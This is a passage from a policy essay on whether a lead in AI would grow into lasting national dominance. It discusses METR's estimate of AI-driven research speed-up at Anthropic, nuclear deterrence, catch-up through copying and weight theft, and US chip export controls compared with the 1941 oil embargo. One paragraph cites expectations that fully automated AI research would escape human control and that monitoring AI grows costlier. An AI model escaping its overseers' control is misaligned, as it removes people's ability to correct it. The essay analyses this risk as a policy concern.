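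The most detailed evidence on the speed-up comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Over eleven weeks, a small METR team studied internal test results, computing power and staffing at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help.

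The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

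Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It may well not compound, because one doubling of the pace does not guarantee another. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. It is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra argued later that week that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.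 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Evidence from other companies is more mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. By late November, one of the laboratory's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

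Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to devise a training method as good as one people had recently invented, which neither model had been exposed to. Both fell far short. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

AI has probably begun to speed up AI research, at least on tasks with clear answers. It is much less clear whether this is increasing anyone's lead. Comparing Anthropic with its own past cannot settle the question, because its rivals may be speeding up too.

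### From a lead to dominance

An occupied factory usually added less to the conqueror's power than it had to the defeated country's. A country with a lead in AI faces a similar loss, because not everything a model can do in a laboratory adds to the country's strength.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of dominance. A country might get a weapon that lets it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys an enemy's power grid and other infrastructure. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons too. Aschenbrenner expects AI to provide the second kind. He imagines billions of drones, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

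Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity and other general-purpose technologies in a 2023 article. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) summarize the article as concluding that this history makes it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. An army still needs large numbers of its most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

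In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why it takes time to turn an AI's ideas into military power. If an AI had a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work together, somebody would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small production questions on which people and organizations disagree. The armed forces would then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country best uses AI to improve its arms industry, and that this will depend more on politics and organization than on the AI. Japan had a similar problem in Manchukuo, which had plenty of coal and ore but never made nearly as much steel as its planners wanted.

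In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leading country's military capability has to jump very quickly, because if it rises gradually, other countries can start their own projects and roughly keep up. It also has to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. They think the leading country might not gain a decisive advantage if AI spreads through economies as slowly as Industrial Revolution technologies did.

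The delay between idea and weapon protects the laggards, but it will shorten if AI can eventually design, build and run factories. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. We can infer little from electricity about a technology that might do the engineers' work as well as give them better tools. For now, though, a lead in software probably loses much of its value before it can be turned into weapons.

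### The decline of cumulativity since 1945

Van Evera argued in 1999 that most resources had become much less cumulative since the Second World War, meaning that holding them did less to help a country gain or protect others. One reason was nuclear weapons, because gaining or losing a province has little effect on the safety of a country that can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Long-range missiles also made distant bases and buffer zones less valuable.

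Fearon thinks AI will leave the protection that nuclear weapons give weaker countries largely unchanged. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more. Even a country that AI had made enormously rich could not safely use its wealth to seize territory from a nuclear rival.

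A country could escape this only by destroying all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or by building a nearly perfect defense. Fearon doubts that AI could make a country confident of doing either. A disarming attack would have thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. To use invented figures, an attacker that must destroy 100 hidden weapons, with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent for each weapon, the chance rises to 90 percent, but that still leaves about a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives and could destroy a city.

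The defender can also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or smuggling small bombs into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because nobody can define it usefully. They note that viruses were real even when people found them hard to conceive of. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon's case is persuasive for AI that resembles today's, but it gets weaker the further AI exceeds human ability. It also doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons. He accepts that early users of AI could win territory from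 them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

Van Evera's other main reason was that rich countries had come to depend on advanced technology. German police could force a French steel mill to keep running, but a high-technology economy needs workers who have computers, scientific journals and foreign contacts, which they can also use to organize resistance. An occupier who takes these away ruins the industry he came for. The Soviet Union faced this problem with its own citizens in the 1980s. Nationalism and cheap weapons had also made hostile populations more expensive to police, and modern warfare had made unwilling conscripts almost useless.

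AI might reverse several of these changes. If it did the work of engineers, a conqueror would need fewer willing experts. AI surveillance could reduce the number of police an occupation requires, and drones could replace soldiers who might desert. A captured data center might be more like a mine than a laboratory, since it would need only guards, electricity and a few technicians. But its owners could erase the models and wreck the chips much faster than the Soviets disabled the oilfield at Maikop.

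Van Evera described a decline in how much conquest builds on itself, which depended partly on how much conquerors needed skilled people to cooperate. AI could reduce that need, though this is speculation, since no country has tried to profit from AI captured from another. Nuclear weapons seem likely to remain the stronger barrier to conquest where countries have them.

### Whether the losers can catch up

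Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the size of a lead in AI may matter more than the level reached. Believers in a race often write as though a particular level of AI would give its owner power over everyone at the level below. But a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 and not one at level 29, so the winner would have to get far ahead and stay there.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would easily build on itself. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier may be harder than following it. A follower can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation, often through ordinary paid access. A follower might instead steal the better model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. On a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means that a company can withstand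 the highest-priority operations of the best-equipped states, observers generally put AI companies at 2 or 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that better algorithms might overcome the diminishing returns, especially if AI keeps inventing them.

Some companies publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026, and Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that it led open-weight models in early December. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. This is good evidence that followers can stay within months of the leaders, but weaker evidence against Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

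In a pitch to investors quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic once predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. If so, followers should start taking longer to match the leaders. But Anthropic also redacted information from the METR assessment that it said could accelerate other developers, which implies that others could close some of the gap by learning what it knows.

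Public comparisons can also miss a lead, because companies use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that have agreed to slow down. In its model, the longer a company's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before a rival responds, and the more it can gain by breaking the agreement. Customers, including other AI developers, also cannot use a new model before its release.

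Rivals can try to stop a leading AI project as well as copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues, who make a strong case for the value of moving first, oppose an American bid for a monopoly largely because of how others would respond. They do not expect China to wait quietly for the result of a giant project in the desert, which satellites would easily spot. They want each side to deter the other by threatening to sabotage any bid for a monopoly. Some governments might consider preventive war.

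Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, that is a reason not to race for it. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it could hide a huge project, or if its rivals thought they might win. Advocates of racing usually assume that rivals do understand, secrecy would be very difficult, and the leader could lose a close race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to.

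Aschenbrenner replies, in effect, that a comfortable lead would make the world safer. The United States could use part of it to make AI safe, and once its victory was certain it could offer China a deal. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China does not attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and if the United States can then intimidate China or disarm it without unacceptable losses. Germany's early gains also looked secure until Britain and France decided to resist the next one.

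Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the AI race yet exists in the form many Americans describe. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and stand to benefit from favorable policies. Rendall and colleagues compare them to the interest groups in Snyder's *Myths of Empire*. The companies may still be right despite their interests, but if talk of a race persuades China that it is in one, China may start competing.

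### Where the comparison with land fails

An AI lead can grow without seizing anything from anyone. Germany had to occupy France to use its factories, and the occupation made enemies and tied down troops. An AI company can improve its models in its own buildings with willing employees. It competes with others for chips, electricity and skilled people, but it has no hostile population to police. There is also no event like the occupation of Prague to warn other countries, so they may start balancing against the leader later, or too early because of a rumor.

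Ideas and model weights can also have many owners at once. France lost a steel mill when Germany seized it, but the owner of model weights still has them after a spy copies them. The transfer discount is small, because the copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough chips and the skill to run it. The theft does not weaken the victim's AI, but it may wipe out the victim's lead. A country that worries about its relative position therefore has to guard knowledge much more closely than it would a mine.

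A lead in AI could build on itself with fewer resources than conquest did because it requires no occupation, but it could also disappear faster than an empire because others can copy it.

AI may also become harder to control as it becomes more useful. Germany could control French workers through their wages and rations, but nobody has a comparable way to control a superintelligent machine. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if people let AI research run itself at full speed with today's safeguards, they would very probably lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues count this among the main dangers of a race, because haste would leave less time for safety work. Monitoring AI is a kind of policing, so part of the extraction cost could rise as AI becomes more useful, and the winner of the race might gain nothing it could use.

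### What a government should measure first

The history of conquest gives no reason to presume that an AI lead will fade. Hitler badly overrated what Ukraine would supply, and Japan's advance into China consumed much of what it was meant to provide. But an adviser who had told Hitler in 1939 that conquest never pays would have been wrong about the Czech arms works and about France. How much Germany and Japan gained depended on what they took, how long they had to use it and who joined the war against them. A government that is thinking of acting on the winner-take-all view can look for similar information about AI:

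- How many months do rivals take to match the leader, and is the number rising? *Agreements Have a Clock* defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop and still be ahead. The comparison should include models that companies have not released.
- Does each new model speed up research by more than the last one did? One company's figures are not enough, because a speed-up that every company shares may leave the order unchanged.
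- How much of the lead can others copy? Officials could record how soon rivals reproduce a new method after its inventors publish or leak it, and could hire teams to try to steal model weights.
- How long does a new capability take to reach the armed forces in useful numbers? A model's test scores do not answer this, but production figures and military exercises can help.
- Could rivals' nuclear forces survive the best attack that AI is likely to make possible? The answer should include the decoys and other defenses that rivals would add once they saw the danger.
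- What are other countries doing in response? An estimate of the lead's value should subtract the new projects, alliances and sabotage that it provokes.

Some of these figures would be more useful together. If the pace of research doubled while catch-up time stayed at six months, the gap in capability would double. It would then matter a great deal whether the leader could turn that gap into weapons within six months. If weapons took three years, the follower would have the same AI long before the leader could deploy them.

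Private companies hold much of this information. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to some of it, then decided how much they could publish. A government could require companies to show it more, but it would have to keep what it learned secret, because a leak could shorten the lead it was trying to measure.

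## Do controls on AI chips repeat the effects of the 1941 oil embargo?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and some commentators see a resemblance to the oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, made the comparison when he interviewed Michael Barnhart about Barnhart's book on Japan's search for self-sufficiency. American officials had argued over which grades of gasoline to sell Japan, and Schneider thought this closely matched the debate over how advanced a chipmaking process to let the Chinese technology company Huawei use.

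Barnhart advised Americans to find out how the Chinese government makes decisions, because their predecessors had misread Japan. In the 1930s, the prevailing view in the State Department was that Japan looked strong but depended so heavily on imports that it would never risk war with the United States. Barnhart did not predict that chip controls would lead to war.

In this comparison, a country depends on a rival for something it needs, and the rival withholds it. The country decides it cannot remain dependent, so it either builds its own supply or takes someone else's. Japan tried both. China has so far been building its own supply, but it also claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

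### American controls and Chinese chips in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the controls to October 7, 2022, when the bureau, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. American policy has generally tightened since then, but with several reversals:

- November 2023: The bureau extends its license requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In May 2026 it reminds exporters that this still applies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
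- April 2025: The government halts sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the limits. Three months later it lets them resume, as Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. Officials will judge each application separately, and China can receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers do.
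- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the renting of chips abroad and requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

The November rule covers data centers that supply Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a limit, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance. The January rule lets China apply for chips that score up to 21,000, so the limit equals about 570 of the most powerful of these chips. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping even the data-center chips it had permission to sell to China, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

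Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of Nvidia's business in China. Nvidia had about 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI computing before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips had more than half of the market by July 2026, but that Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) puts Huawei's expected 2026 revenue from AI chips at about $12 billion, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

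These figures overstate how close China is to self-sufficiency, because they measure shares of a market that the controls have restricted. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind through 2030. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that this share was falling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center.

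The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately uses generous assumptions about Huawei and still finds it falling behind. It assumes that Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, but Huawei's computing power would still fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei's chips did not improve, Nvidia's output of computing power would have to grow about twelvefold in those two years.

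### Oil burns, but chips keep working

After the 1941 embargo, Japan had limited time before its ships used up its oil reserves. Chips, by contrast, keep working after the supplier stops selling them, as do models that a company has already trained. Chip controls would therefore mainly set China back relative to countries that could still buy more.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Two countries each start with a stock of 100 units, one of oil and the other of chips. The first burns 50 units of oil a year. The second loses a tenth of its chips to breakdowns each year, while its rival's computing power doubles.

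| Years after the cutoff | Oil left | Computing power left | Rival's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 200 |
| 2 | 0 | 81 | 400 |
| 3 | 0 | 73 | 800 |

After two years the first country's navy cannot leave port. The second country can still do about four-fifths of what it did before, but it has only a fifth of its rival's computing power. If its leaders think AI will decide the balance of power, they may believe they are running out of time to act. But unlike Japan's leaders in 1941, they have no date by which they must fight or give way.

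One part of the chip supply, the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need to get data quickly, is more like oil. Huawei has been supplementing Chinese-made memory with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and each chip it builds uses up some of that stock. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. That would be a serious setback for Chinese AI, but existing chips would keep working, and Chinese memory makers are expanding.

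The 1941 cutoff also did much broader damage, since Japan lost most of its foreign trade, and its warships and merchant fleet needed the oil. China can still trade in most goods, and its ships and power stations do not run on AI chips. The November rule even exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia and send the result home over the internet, whereas a navy needs fuel in its own tanks. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-center company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese firms this kind of remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals for Nvidia chips totaled $12 billion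 and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Other chips reach China through smugglers. A U.S. House committee alleges that their networks are sophisticated, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). Newtalk cites a Reuters investigation that found more than $3 billion worth of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling oil on a useful scale would have been much harder for Japan in 1941, because tankers are easy to see and oil can be burned only once. But rented chips are an insecure supply, because the United States can put pressure on their owners.

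Chinese developers can also get more out of the chips they have. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies have published with their models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Both may be right, and Chinese models are close to the frontier even though Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's chips.

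Substituting better algorithms for chips has a limit, because a company with twenty times as many chips can use the same published methods. Efficiency therefore does more to keep Chinese AI useful than to close a gap in computing power.

Chips are harder to replace than oil in one respect. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) points out that a country can buy oil from many sellers, while one or two firms control several steps in making AI, with no good substitutes in the near term. In 1941, however, Japan could make little use of other oil sellers because Britain and the Netherlands joined the American freeze.

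China can also answer an embargo with one of its own in ways that Japan could not, so it has less need to respond with force. The Americans needed some Japanese goods, and Schneider recalls from Barnhart's book that the U.S. Army worried about its supply of silk for parachutes. But China has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and it supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

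### What a captured chip plant would yield

Japan answered the oil embargo by seizing oilfields, and it soon restored much of their output. The closest equivalent for China would be to seize Taiwan's chip plants, but China would probably gain much less from them.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, American and allied controls on equipment have left SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, stuck at the "7-nanometer" process, several generations behind the best plants. SMIC has its own buildings, willing engineers and a government that badly wants it to succeed, but it cannot easily advance without foreign machines.

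A captured Taiwanese plant would start with better machines, but they would still need spare parts, software and specialist repairs from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which would almost certainly stop providing them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. Taiwanese engineers might leave, refuse to work or damage the equipment, and guards could not run the plant in their place. Sabotage would also be harder to spot than in a steel mill, because a fault too small to see can make a chip fail.

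The transfer discount could therefore be close to total once the plant had used up its spare parts. Nobody has captured such a plant, so this is an inference from SMIC's difficulties and what the machines need. The discount would shrink as China learned to make more of the equipment itself.

Even if China couldn't use Taiwan's chip plants after conquering the island, it could still benefit from depriving the United States of them. If the plants stopped, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, while Huawei could keep making its own. But American data centers would keep the chips they already had, so China would start far behind. It would have to fight a war to narrow the gap, and would do so only slowly.

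The controls do affect this calculation in one way, by reducing what China would lose if it attacked Taiwan. If China bought its best chips from Taiwan's plants, an attack would cut off that supply, but the controls limit what it can buy.

### Do the controls slow China or drive it to self-sufficiency?

The Council on Foreign Relations wants the controls to remain because Huawei cannot make up the shortfall. According to Newtalk's summary of the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes China's considerable gap in computing power mainly to American controls. The Commission finds that China's armed forces still want Nvidia chips because Chinese ones do not meet their needs. On this view, the controls slow a military rival without threatening it with collapse, which would give China's leaders much less reason to gamble on war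 than Japan's had.

There is strong evidence that the controls have limited China's computing power. The evidence that they have held back its AI models is weaker, since the best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones. The controls might matter more in the future, as companies use more chips to run AI and to do research with it.

Critics think the controls confirm the fear that makes China want its own supply. Hugging Face notes that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened. In May 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Forkast also cites a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese-made chips will rise from 17 percent of the market in 2023 to 55 percent in 2027. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling to China, but orders have shifted.

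Other countries share China's fear of dependence. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) finds that a growing number of countries are looking for alternatives to foreign AI, even when the alternatives are worse.

China's ambition to make its own chips predates the controls, however. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for more domestic chips. But Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia, as the 90 percent share shows. The controls gave them a commercial reason to buy Chinese chips, as their government wanted. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are now among Huawei's large customers.

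A country can want self-sufficiency without wanting conquest. Japan's officers turned to conquest partly because Japan needed oilfields, which industry could not create. China can build chip plants at home, though good ones will take years. If it succeeds, the United States will lose a source of pressure, but China will have solved its problem without attacking anyone.

Policy reversals since 2025 may have combined the drawbacks of both approaches. Chinese buyers learned that Washington could stop a shipment at any time, but they also had periods when they could stock up. Case-by-case review of chip sales could also turn into a complete cutoff without top officials deciding on one, as Roosevelt's partial oil embargo did.

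### What would make the comparison closer

A wider cutoff would bring China's position closer to Japan's. The United States has already written a rule that would extend restrictions to the affiliates of companies on the Bureau of Industry and Security's lists. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) delayed that rule until November 9, 2026. If controls reached the ordinary chips in cars, telephones and factory machines, or if Washington froze Chinese assets, China's leaders would face damage to the whole economy, not only to its most advanced AI.

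American demands would also matter. Japan's leaders could end the oil embargo only by giving up conquests. The chip controls come with no comparable ultimatum, which makes them less humiliating, but China also has no clear concession it could make to end them.

The most dangerous change might be if China's leaders came to believe that an American lead in AI was about to become permanent. That belief would give them the deadline that a chip shortage does not create by itself. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that AI would easily lead to such a war between the United States and China, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see strong evidence of it, and because both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war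 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

In that case, China might attack Taiwan's chip plants, or American data centers, to slow the United States down, even if it expected to get no working chips from the plants. Washington could misjudge the danger as the officials Barnhart describes did, by reasoning that China would lose too much from a war to start one.
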